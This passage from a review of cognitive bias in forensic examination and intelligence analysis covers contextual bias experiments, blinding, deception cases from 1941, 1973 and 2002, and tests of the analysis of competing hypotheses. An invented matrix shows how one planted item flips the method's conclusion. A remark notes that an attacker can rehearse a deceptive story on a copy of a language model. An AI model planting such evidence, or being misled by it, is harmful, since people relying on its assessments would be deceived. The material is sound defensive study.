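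Age may still be a legitimate guide when a laboratory can't test for everything. Hamnett and Dror do not recommend hiding such information at this stage. They want laboratories to follow a consistent procedure based on evidence about who uses which drugs, and to record their reasons whenever they depart from it.

Dror and colleagues ran a similar comparison with forensic pathologists in 2021. Each pathologist read one of two accounts of a child's death, which differed in the child's race and in who was caring for the child. Decisions differed between the two groups, but because both facts changed together, their effects can't be separated. The researchers conceded this in *For the Defense*, a magazine for defence lawyers, but maintained that non-medical information had improperly influenced the decisions either way. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial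 Recognition Searches* also names anthropology and bloodstain pattern analysis as affected disciplines.

### How far to trust these experiments

In 2019 Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, one question the review covered was whether the clothes found with a skeleton affect an anthropologist's judgement of its sex. The review concluded that even experienced examiners may be susceptible to confirmation bias. The numbers of studies and disciplines show how widely researchers have looked for bias. Later authors often quote them as a measure of the strength of the evidence, but they cannot be used to estimate how often irrelevant information changes a verdict.

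In *An inconvenient truth*, Curley, Munro and Lages (2020) used the same review to argue that the research was too weak for firm recommendations. They point out that 13 of the 21 studies of practitioners had fewer than 25 participants. The average was about 37, but one study with 192 people raised it considerably. Some experiments had no control group, including the one in which five fingerprint examiners heard the false Mayfield story. Very few studies showed that the bias made examiners less accurate, and some well-known results came from experiments on students.

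Jeff Kukucka, a psychologist who had run some of the criticised experiments, replied in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones* (2020). Curley and colleagues had written that the studies consistently failed to hide their purpose from participants, but Cooper and Meterko had found a critical failure of this kind in only one of the 29. Kukucka also noted that several experimenters had disguised their tests as routine casework, which is hard to arrange and requires laboratory managers to cooperate. The critics had also wrongly described the participants in one of Kukucka's papers as psychology undergraduates.

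Curley, Munro and Lages apologised for that mistake in their *Author response* (2020) but defended most of the rest. They were right to reject Kukucka's argument that samples had grown steadily since 2006. Without the single study of 192 people, the increase was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Some newer experiments are larger than the average in the review. Sunde and Dror tested 53 examiners, and *Contextual bias in forensic toxicology decisions* (2024) describes a controlled experiment with 159 working toxicologists in China.

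The more important disagreement is about whether irrelevant context does any harm. Curley and colleagues collected results that suggest it often doesn't. In one fingerprint experiment, participants declared more matches when the crime was severe, but their overall accuracy did not change. In another, suggestive information affected novices more than experts, with novices making 46 errors and experts making 4. Dutch researchers found no effect of irrelevant information on shoe print examinations. Context can even improve some judgements. Students who heard that DNA evidence implicated the suspect before comparing fingerprints became more accurate on matching prints, but less accurate on non-matching ones. In real casework most pairs probably do match, so a bias towards matching could increase the total number of correct answers.

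An invented example shows how contextual information can make an examiner more accurate overall while weakening the evidence. Suppose an examiner recognises 80% of matching pairs and falsely matches 5% of non-matching ones, and news of a confession changes these figures to 90% and 15%. If 80% of the pairs in casework match, the examiner's overall accuracy rises from 83% to 89%. But an innocent suspect is now three times as likely to face a false match. The examiner used to report a match 16 times as often for matching pairs as for non-matching ones (80 / 5), and now does so only 6 times as often (90 / 15). Each reported match is therefore much weaker evidence, and the jury has no way of knowing this.

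Kukucka therefore rejects accuracy as the test. An untrained person could judge fingerprints fairly accurately by repeating the DNA result, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert or treat the opinion as separate evidence. The double counting of a confession, described earlier, happens even when the examiner's verdict is correct. Curley and colleagues' *Reply* accepts that this argument is important and denies recommending that examiners use irrelevant context. It suggests that jurors could instead learn that the items of evidence are connected. This seems optimistic, because jurors would need to know how much the confession had influenced the examiner, which even the examiner usually doesn't know.

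Kukucka's argument is the stronger one for an examiner who answers one narrow question for a court, but it applies less well to a security analyst who must decide whether to close an alert. No jury will later combine the analyst's decision with other evidence, so the analyst has to weigh everything, including how common real attacks are. For the analyst, and for a language model doing the same work, the harm from a misleading hint is the extra missed attacks and false alarms it causes.

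The two sides also disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Thompson (2020), in a letter to the journal, argued that Curley and colleagues had never properly defined irrelevant information, and that this was the only reason they could say it helps. By the definition given earlier, a confession is irrelevant to comparing shoe prints, but a six-month delay between the crime and the collection of the suspect's shoe is relevant, because the sole would have worn down.

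Curley and colleagues answered that the probabilities in that definition are hard to estimate and that practitioners apply it differently. They cite a survey in which roughly 20% to 30% of forensic scientists said they would review a confession, and 6% to 10% said they would review a suspect's criminal history. They add that context can expose errors, since a result that makes no sense given the case may reveal that somebody swapped two samples. This is a good reason for someone in the laboratory to know the case, but the examiner making the comparison need not be that person. The survey also suggests that examiners shouldn't choose what they read, because a sizeable minority would look at the confession.

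### Keeping irrelevant information from examiners

Many forensic examiners do not think they need protection from cognitive bias. Kukucka, Dror and colleagues surveyed forensic scientists in 2017 and found that 71% saw bias as a problem in forensic science as a whole, 52% saw it as a problem in their own discipline, and 26% thought it could affect them personally. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore saw a problem in their discipline but did not think it could affect them. The survey did not measure anyone's bias, so some of them may have been right. But people generally cannot observe their own biases, and examiners who feel immune have little reason to welcome restrictions on what they may read.

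The simplest restriction is blinding, in which a case manager reads the police file and passes on only what the examiner needs. A second examiner then checks the result without knowing the first one's conclusion, which the examiners who checked the Mayfield fingerprint match did know.

Some information is both necessary and suggestive. A handwriting examiner has to see the suspect's writing eventually, but after seeing it may start to find its features in the questioned document. Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order. Researchers first designed it for comparisons like this one, and an expanded version covers other forensic work. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains the principles, which would apply to Sunde and Dror's leak roughly as follows:

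1. A case manager removes the irrelevant facts, including the confession and the wage dispute, and lists the relevant ones, such as the name of the leaked document.
2. The examiner begins with the computer itself and writes down what is there and what it appears to show.
3. The case manager releases the relevant facts one at a time. Those that are least suggestive, most objective and most useful come first.
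4. After each release the examiner may revise the findings, but keeps the earlier version and records the reason for the change.

The second step is harder for a digital examiner than for a handwriting examiner, who starts with a single document. An examiner searching a whole computer needs to know what kind of thing to look for, and a search for "the leaked document" already presupposes a leak. A laboratory could supply a standard list of searches for each type of case, as Hamnett and Dror recommend for drug tests. The record of revisions would still be useful, because a reviewer could see which findings came from the files and which appeared only after the examiner learned something about the suspect.

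A third safeguard, the evidence line-up, has the most direct experimental support. The examiner compares a crime-scene print with several prints instead of just the suspect's. The others, called fillers, come from people known to be uninvolved. Suppose there are five fillers and the suspect is innocent. An examiner who feels sure that there must be a match, but can't tell which print is the suspect's, will pick the suspect's only about one time in six. Otherwise the examiner will pick a filler, which exposes the error. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments in which line-ups consistently reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from false matches. The second experiment indicated that a laboratory could save effort by using line-ups only when someone verifies a match. The first tested novices, so it doesn't show how much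 working examiners would benefit. In digital forensics, a line-up would require several decoy computers with plausible contents, which would be expensive to make and slow to search.

The argument for sequential unmasking is more indirect, relying mainly on experiments in which irrelevant information changed people's judgements. These experiments do not show that releasing relevant information in a particular order prevents the change. Even the benefit of simple blinding is uncertain, since withholding case details made no difference in the experiment by Pena and colleagues. If that result holds in ordinary casework, blinding will correct few verdicts. Courts would still have reason to want blinding, because they could then treat the examiner's opinion and a confession as separate pieces of evidence.

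## Intelligence failures under denial and deception

Blinding protects an examiner from suggestive facts surrounding genuine evidence, but it does not help an intelligence analyst whose subjects have hidden true signs of their intentions (denial) or planted false ones (deception).

### Strengthening what the target already believes

Suppose an enemy expects a general to land an army in the north. The general can land there after persuading the enemy to expect a southern landing, or land in the south while reinforcing what the enemy already expects. Heuer (1981) argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that the second plan is much safer. People tend to perceive what they expect and to fit new information into what they already think, so the general needs to do much less to keep the enemy misled.

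What American writers on deception call Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general, holds that it is easier to reinforce a target's existing belief than to change it. It is the first maxim in a 1980 CIA handbook (Regens and Vandepeer, 2023, *Piercing the Veil of Darkness?*). Heuer, a former CIA officer, discussed the principle in a chapter of Daniel, Herbig and colleagues' *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), which came from CIA-funded research at the Naval Postgraduate School. Heuer's evidence came mostly from psychology experiments, few of which involved intelligence analysts, plus military cases collected by the American researcher Barton Whaley. Heuer repeated several of the experiments informally with classes of analysts but did not report the results in detail, and acknowledged how hard it is to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical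 mistake.

The Normandy landings of June 1944 are a standard example. German commanders expected the main invasion near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies simulated an army in south-east England and used agents' reports and rumours to present Normandy as a preliminary to a larger landing at Calais. According to Daniel and colleagues, powerful German forces waited there for six weeks after the real invasion began. But the Germans were not completely certain, and had spread their troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues therefore distinguish deceptions that make a target sure of something false from those that only leave it unsure what to believe.

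A deception that fits what the target already believes can work even if it is carried out clumsily. During the Second World War, the British secretly controlled a number of German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. Heuer recounts that the agent's behaviour became increasingly blatant, but the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides. Changing a belief takes more precision, because the target may miss a clue that seems obvious to the people who planted it. An attacker can test a story on a copy of a language model first, which wartime deceivers could not do with Hitler.

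### Why first impressions outlive their evidence

Intelligence analysts usually start work on a problem when the evidence is least clear. Heuer cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter in which people who first saw a blurred picture had more trouble recognising it later, even after it became clearer. Analysts similarly have to interpret an unclear situation early, then receive further evidence in small pieces. No single piece is enough to overturn the interpretation, and they rarely have time to go back and consider all the pieces together. Once the interpretation is published, their organisation also has a reason to defend it.

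An impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, volunteers tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The researchers told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, then explained that they had assigned these results at random. The volunteers and people who had watched them still tended to believe what the results had suggested about the volunteers' ability.

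Heuer offers an explanation that he calls somewhat speculative. When people receive a piece of evidence, they work out a chain of causes that would account for it. That chain remains just as plausible after the evidence is discredited, and it comes easily to mind, so the event that the evidence suggested still seems likely. For example, someone who hears that a general is moving troops may think of several good reasons for the general to attack. Those reasons will still seem good after the report turns out to be false.

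Outside the laboratory, evidence rarely loses all its value. If an intelligence officer hears that an agent is working for the enemy, the news may be false. Even if it is true, the agent's earlier reports may still be accurate, since a double agent has to pass on some accurate information to be believed. Both possibilities are reasonable, but they let the officer keep almost any impression the agent has created. The officer may even doubt the news because it conflicts with that impression.

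### The German attack on the Soviet Union, June 1941

In the spring of 1941 Germany was still fighting Britain. Stalin thought it unlikely that Hitler would start a second war before finishing the first, and expected an ultimatum before any attack. The Germans could not conceal a build-up of millions of men along the Soviet border, so they passed it off as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain and encouraged Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come first. Whaley, quoted by Daniel and colleagues, judged that the ultimatum story left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

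Contrary evidence was plentiful. Churchill sent Stalin a warning in April, and Soviet spies sent others. Late in May an informant told Louis Lochner, the Associated Press bureau chief in Berlin, that the Germans would invade at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, which was the correct date. Because Stalin suspected that the British wanted to draw him into their war, he could dismiss their warnings as self-interested.

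Some accurate warnings also looked false because the Germans postponed the attack, which they had first planned for May. Whaley (1969) found in *Stratagem* that about 44% of 162 military operations with a planned date started late. A spy who correctly reported the original date could therefore lose credibility just before sending the final warning, as Whaley thinks happened to Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo.

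Because Stalin expected an ultimatum, more reports of troops also could not help him tell whether Hitler meant to attack or only to threaten an attack and extract concessions. A large army on the border was likely in both cases, and about equally so. An ultimatum would have been evidence of a bluff, but its absence proved nothing while Stalin could still expect one to arrive, and he was still waiting when the invasion began on 22 June.

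### The Egyptian and Syrian attack, October 1973

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to challenge Israel's control of the skies, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". It had a sound basis in what Egyptian leaders had said they needed. But President Sadat had since decided on a limited attack across the Suez Canal. Anti-aircraft missiles would protect the attacking forces, so Egypt did not need control of the skies.

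Egypt disguised its preparations as a large autumn exercise. It had repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home during the year, and it publicly released some shortly before the attack. Israel had raised its readiness in the spring, at considerable expense, and no attack had followed. Military intelligence had predicted no war at that time, so the episode strengthened its reputation and made another mobilisation harder to justify.

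By early October Israel knew that Egypt and Syria had massed troops. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in late September. Soviet families began to leave both countries two days before the war. Israeli intelligence attributed the Egyptian movements to the exercise and the Syrian ones to fear of an Israeli strike, since Israel had recently shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft. The Soviet evacuation was harder to explain, but could have reflected the same fear or a quarrel with the Arab governments. On 5 October military intelligence still rated war unlikely. A well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel that night, and the attack came the next afternoon.

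Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but judging them separately was a mistake because an attack would have explained all the signs at once. American analysts made a similar mistake. Heuer describes a secret American review in which they recalled hastily comparing each day's reports with the previous day's. They produced reports "in an assembly line fashion" without examining the accumulated evidence as a whole.

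### The American estimate of Iraqi weapons, October 2002

In 2002 American analysts believed in a deception that did not exist, whereas analysts in 1941 and 1973 had overlooked a real one. Iraq had concealed much of its weapons programmes from international inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991, and the analysts assumed that it was doing so again. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an official American inquiry, they estimated in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a weapon by the end of the decade. The analysts also believed that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities.

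The claim about mobile facilities came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* describes the alarming detail of his stories and the persistent doubts about his credibility. The American government still used his claims in its case for war without qualification. Investigators later established that he had been out of Iraq at times when he claimed to have worked on the weapons. In *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), German officials say they had warned the Americans that his information was "not proven". They had an obvious interest in saying so after the war, but the inquiry also found that there had been doubts before it.

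Curveball gave a detailed account of something analysts already thought likely. No enemy government had sent him, but his account had much the same effect as a successful deception. The error was also hard to correct. The Los Angeles Times reports that CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit it had been fooled were forced out of their jobs. The agency was protecting its position, which the psychology of first impressions cannot explain.

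After interviewing hundreds of experts, the WMD Commission concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons (quoted in MTV's *U.S. Intelligence Was 'Dead Wrong' About WMDs, Report Says*). It also found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons rather than evidence that it did. They attributed the gaps in what they knew to Iraqi concealment.

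A calculation shows the flaw in that reasoning. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons. Inspectors search and find nothing, as they certainly would if there were no weapons.

| Chance that a search finds nothing if weapons exist | Analyst's belief after one empty search | After ten independent empty searches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 78% | 58% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

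If a government could hide weapons perfectly, an empty search would not be evidence either way about whether they exist. If concealment is slightly less than perfect, a long series of empty searches should considerably reduce confidence that there are weapons. Active signs of hiding, such as trucks leaving a site just before an inspection, could be evidence of weapons because they might be more likely if weapons exist. But a government may have other secrets to protect, and Saddam Hussein also had a reason to let Iran think he was still dangerous.

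In 2004 the British review led by Lord Butler found that British assessments went as far as the available intelligence could support. It also found that analysts had overreacted to past errors. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and afterwards they tended to assume the worst. The committee found no deliberate distortion, but it was surprised that nobody reconsidered the quality of the intelligence in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors were finding little.

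Heuer had warned two decades earlier that greater alertness to deception could make analysts worse. If they suspect all the evidence, they have to rely more on their preconceptions, and they will reject as deceptive the reports that don't fit them. They can also make almost any fact agree with the theory that an enemy is hiding something. As a precaution against deception, Whaley suggested that analysts plot dummy tanks and guns on their maps along with the real ones, because the dummies could reveal where the enemy wanted analysts to look. Analysts usually removed the dummies once they had identified them and studied only the real weapons.

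### Whaley's collection of military cases

Whaley tried to use counts instead of anecdotes. He searched histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for every major operation that opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both, and found 68. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples, which he did not present as a complete list or a statistical sample. He also added 53 operations known to have involved neither surprise nor deception. The table omits one strategic case, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which he added too late to include in most of the analysis.

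| | Surprise and deception | Surprise only | Deception only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic cases | 49 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Tactical examples | 25 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Comparison operations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 |

In this table, surprise followed deception in 49 of 56 strategic cases (88%) and 25 of 28 tactical ones (89%). Heuer cites Whaley for a success rate of 91%, slightly higher than either figure.

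The rate of surprise without deception is much harder to obtain. In the strategic list it is 11 out of 11, because Whaley left out operations with neither surprise nor deception. Adding the 53 comparison operations lowers it to 11 out of 64, or 17%. If he had collected 530, it would have been 2%. The rate depends on how many comparison operations he chose to add, so the cases cannot show how much deception increases the chance of surprise.

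Even the 88% may be too high. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, Whaley says that only six cases were already labelled as deception when he came across them. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This was a sensible way to discover unknown deceptions, but it made him more likely to find those that had worked. If he had missed as many failed deceptions as he found, the rate would fall from 88% to 78%. Whaley therefore goes too far when he says the evidence irrefutably shows that deceivers almost always succeed.

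The collection does not directly test Magruder's principle either. Heuer reports from it that 79% of cases exploited the target's preconceptions, but even combined with the overall success rate, this does not show whether those deceptions succeeded more often than the rest. Suppose 79 of 100 deceptions exploited preconceptions and 91 of the 100 succeeded. If all nine failures were among the 21 that went against the target's beliefs, only 57% of those 21 succeeded, which supports the principle. If all nine were among the other 79, all 21 succeeded, which counts against it.

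Ten cases in which detailed attack plans reached the enemy in advance are stronger evidence. The enemy believed all five fabricated sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fabrications. Tossing a coin would give a result that bad only about one time in a hundred. The principle predicts this pattern, because a fabricated plan can be written to match what the enemy expects, while a real plan for a surprise attack probably won't match. But ten cases are very few, and they come from the same selective search.

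Whaley also found that false alarms were more common before operations that achieved surprise (17 of 102) than before those that did not (3 of 61). In at least five of the 17, some of the supposedly false alarms were accurate when given, but the attacker then changed the date. In the same collection, attacking on a Friday also appears to quadruple the chance of surprise, which Whaley could not explain. With so many comparisons among so few cases, some striking patterns will be due to chance.

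Estimates of how often military operations involve deception depend heavily on which cases are chosen. Skeffington's later study, *Military Deception in Focus*, used a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of military operations, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. The figure for Whaley's strategic list was 84%, but a high figure is expected there because an operation could be included for involving deception. Skeffington's figures measure how often commanders use deception, not how often it succeeds.

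### Missing successes and hindsight

Historians study surprise attacks more often than feared attacks that never came. Abraham Ben-Zvi compared five failures to foresee an attack, including those of 1941 and 1973. In each, specific signs of preparation conflicted with a long-held assumption about the enemy, and the assumption prevailed. Ben-Zvi recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer objected that the comparison omitted cases in which analysts had correctly dismissed alarming signs as exercises or bluffs. Without those cases, nobody can tell how many false alarms the recommendation would cause.

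Analysts also suspect attacks and deceptions that do not exist. When Sadat announced in November 1977 that he wanted to visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence thought he was most likely disguising preparations for another war. He made the visit, and peace between the two countries followed. This error receives far less attention than the 1973 error, although both concerned Egypt and may have been connected. An accurate warning can also become a false alarm if the defender mobilises and the attacker gives up.

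A list of notorious failures also cannot show whether experts fail less often than other people, because it leaves out the times experts were right. This limits what can be concluded from a remark by Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, who writes in the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that experts were caught out in such failures as much as anybody.

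Hindsight creates a different distortion. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. When the same people later tried to remember their answers, they tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events that had happened. Members of an inquiry into a surprise attack face the same difficulty because they know which reports were true and can put them in order, while the original analysts saw them mixed with false and irrelevant ones. Whaley found some warning in every case he studied, but analysts also receive warnings of many attacks that never come.

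Historical cases of deception do not give a failure rate per judgement. Suppose an intelligence service assesses the risk of invasion every day for 30 years and misses the only invasion. It has been right on all but one of about 11,000 days, yet its sensitivity is zero. A language model's error rate on a set of test cases is not comparable to either number, and is even less comparable to the success rate of deceptions that historians happened to find. The historical cases are useful for designing tests because they show which kinds of false evidence have misled experienced people.

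### Bias or weak evidence?

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and analysts need preconceptions to make sense of it. Reforms tend to replace one error with another, since a service that warns more readily also raises more false alarms. Betts thought that in the best-known failures, the political leaders who received the intelligence most often made the worst mistakes, and Stalin is an obvious example.

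Robert Jervis, also a political scientist at Columbia, found many faults in the analysis behind the Iraq failure. Analysts had not seriously considered other explanations for Saddam's behaviour, and had paid too little attention to what their sources were not reporting. But Jervis concluded that better methods would have made them less certain without changing their conclusion. Given Iraq's history, it was plausible that it still had weapons, and there was little direct evidence that it did not. Betts also thought the conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, and that the analysts' failure was not making clear how thin the evidence was.

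They are persuasive about the conclusion, but the excessive confidence was itself a serious error. Leaders deciding whether to go to war need to know whether their analysts are 60% or 95% sure. A method such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, which makes analysts compare the evidence with several explanations, might have reduced the overconfidence even if they still preferred the same explanation.

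Whaley thought that people who blamed an intelligence failure on weak evidence could miss the enemy's part in weakening it. Roberta Wohlstetter's well-known study of Pearl Harbor had described warnings as signals that analysts failed to pick out from background noise. Whaley objected that an opponent may have planted some of the noise. If so, an analyst who treats conflicting reports as ordinary confusion will overlook that somebody arranged them.

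Identifying bias requires knowing how far an analyst's opinion moved and how far it should have moved. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an attack this month at 2%. They then see troop movements that are five times as likely before an attack as at other times. One correctly raises the estimate to about 9%, while the other explains the movements away and stays at 2%. Both report that an attack is unlikely. If the attack comes, only the second analyst was biased, but a historian will see the same failure in both.

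## Experiments with intelligence analysts

Experimenters can tell whether bias or weak evidence caused an error more easily than historians can, because they choose the evidence and can show everyone the same items in the same order. Few such experiments have studied intelligence analysts, and most of those tested whether the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias.

### Three explanations for an explosion

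MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the American government, ran one of the most detailed of these experiments. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 volunteers to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Twelve of the volunteers had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. The Navy had considered three explanations: a sailor had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. Nobody has established which is right, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

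The volunteers read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each seemed. They also rated how strongly every item supported or contradicted each explanation, on a scale from +2 to −2. Half the volunteers used ACH and rated the items as they read them, while the other half rated all 60 at the end.

If beliefs affect how people weigh evidence, someone who favours an explanation after one round should rate the next round's evidence as more supportive of it than other people do. Cheikes and colleagues tested this by correlating each person's confidence in an explanation with that person's ratings of the next 15 items of evidence. The combined correlation was 0.31, so earlier confidence accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

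People rarely reversed the meaning of the evidence. On items that the researchers thought clearly pointed one way, only 14 of 984 ratings pointed the other way. The bias mainly affected the strength of the ratings. For example, evidence for a favoured explanation might get +2 and comparable evidence for another only +1.

The correlation could have another cause, because the researchers did not assign the early beliefs at random. An engineer who distrusts psychological profiles would doubt the sabotage theory in the first round and also rate later psychological evidence low, even if the early doubt had no influence on the later rating. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving different people different opening evidence.

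ACH appeared to help only the volunteers without intelligence experience. The table gives the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings in each group.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No intelligence experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

The difference in the bottom row is large, and the researchers report it as highly significant (p < 0.001). But it comes from only 12 people, and the calculation treats their repeated ratings as 108 separate observations. The five who worked without ACH rated the evidence only at the end, when they could have fitted their ratings to an answer they had already chosen. Cheikes and colleagues checked for this problem among the experienced volunteers and found no sign of it, but reported no such check for the inexperienced ones. Lehner and colleagues' 2008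 article reports the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

The researchers had also arranged the evidence so that the friction theory would start out weak but, in their view, be the best supported by the end. On average, both groups still put the ramming theory first. This may reflect a failure to abandon an early impression, but Cheikes and colleagues call the result weak, and the volunteers did not always share the researchers' view of the evidence.

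### How ACH works, and what one planted item can do

Heuer designed ACH to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe its eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
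2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, from +2 to −2.
4. Remove items that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column, ignoring the positive ones. The explanation with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
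7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

Suppose a neighbouring country's army gathers at the border. It may be planning an attack, holding an exercise, or bluffing to win concessions. In this invented matrix, the neighbour has planted the fourth item of evidence.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather at the border | +2 | +1 | +1 |
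| Field hospitals receive fresh blood | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| The neighbour makes no demands | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| An intercepted order sends the troops home on Friday (planted) | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Negative ratings without the planted order** | **0** | **−1** | **−2** |
| **Negative ratings with it** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |

ACH correctly favours an attack without the order, but favours an exercise once the analyst includes it. The genuine evidence for an attack can't outweigh the order, because the method ignores positive ratings. If the analyst added up all the ratings instead, an attack would still come first, with +3 against +2 for an exercise and 0 for a bluff.

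Ignoring positive ratings sometimes helps, though. If the neighbour planted a newspaper article about the exercise, an analyst might rate it +2 for an exercise and 0 for an attack, since an attacker could also hold exercises. An analyst using ACH would disregard the article, while a simple total of the ratings would now favour an exercise. To mislead a careful user of ACH, the neighbour has to plant evidence that contradicts the true hypothesis. The analyst might then discover the deception in the sixth step, after noticing that the conclusion depends on one intercepted order and investigating its source.

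ACH became part of official training long before anyone had good evidence that it worked. According to Mandel and colleagues, a 2004 US law made structured techniques like ACH mandatory in intelligence production, after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraqi weapons. That year, the MITRE researchers looked for earlier experiments and found only one test of ACH's effectiveness, in which it helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

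### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a stronger test, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had been in the job for 14 months on average. A random half learned ACH in a half-day session before the test and had to use it. The others could use any method and learned ACH afterwards.

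The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent of one another, the correct probabilities are 46% for the Conda tribe and 31% for the next most likely tribe.

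Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda (36%), as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −24 to +29 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. Analysts who used ACH missed the correct values by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for those who did not and 0.33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups was 0.43 standard deviations and was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The ACH users' probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the others. Adjusting everyone's probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15.

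ACH did improve one skill, rating how useful each characteristic was. Mandel and colleagues compared the analysts' ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness, and the average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. Yet among the ACH users, those who rated usefulness well were hardly more accurate than those who did not.

One likely reason is that ACH has no step for base rates. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Another possible reason is that most ACH users did not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 judged the tribes on negative ratings alone, as the method requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Nine of them reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

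A defender of ACH could therefore fairly say that this experiment tested hasty training. But agencies also need to know what happens when ordinary analysts use the method, and the British Ministry of Defence's own manual departs from Heuer's scoring. A better objection is that the task gave the analysts all four explanations, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which is one of the method's main purposes. This also weakens the argument by Dhami and colleagues that ACH should have worked better on their tidy problem than on a messy real one.

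### Other tests of ACH

In 2016, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts. The experiment, described in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), used a disguised version of the case that Iraq had biological and nuclear weapons. Seven of the 46 participants worked in British intelligence, and the rest were staff and students at King's College London.

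ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the conclusion. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

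Enide Maegherman and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that studied which evidence people look for. They gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose further questions. Some had learned ACH, while the rest had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could point to innocence than to guilt, and ACH made no difference to how guilty they thought the suspect was. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. Every student had received some warning about bias, so the experiment doesn't show how one-sided their search would have been without one.

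*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm. Only three of the six included people with intelligence experience, 69 in all. The experiments conflict on whether ACH helps novices. It helped those in the MITRE study but not Whitesmith's participants, most of whom were novices. The MITRE groups were small, so the simplest explanation is that the study's result for novices was partly luck.

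### Whether analysts deserve their reputation

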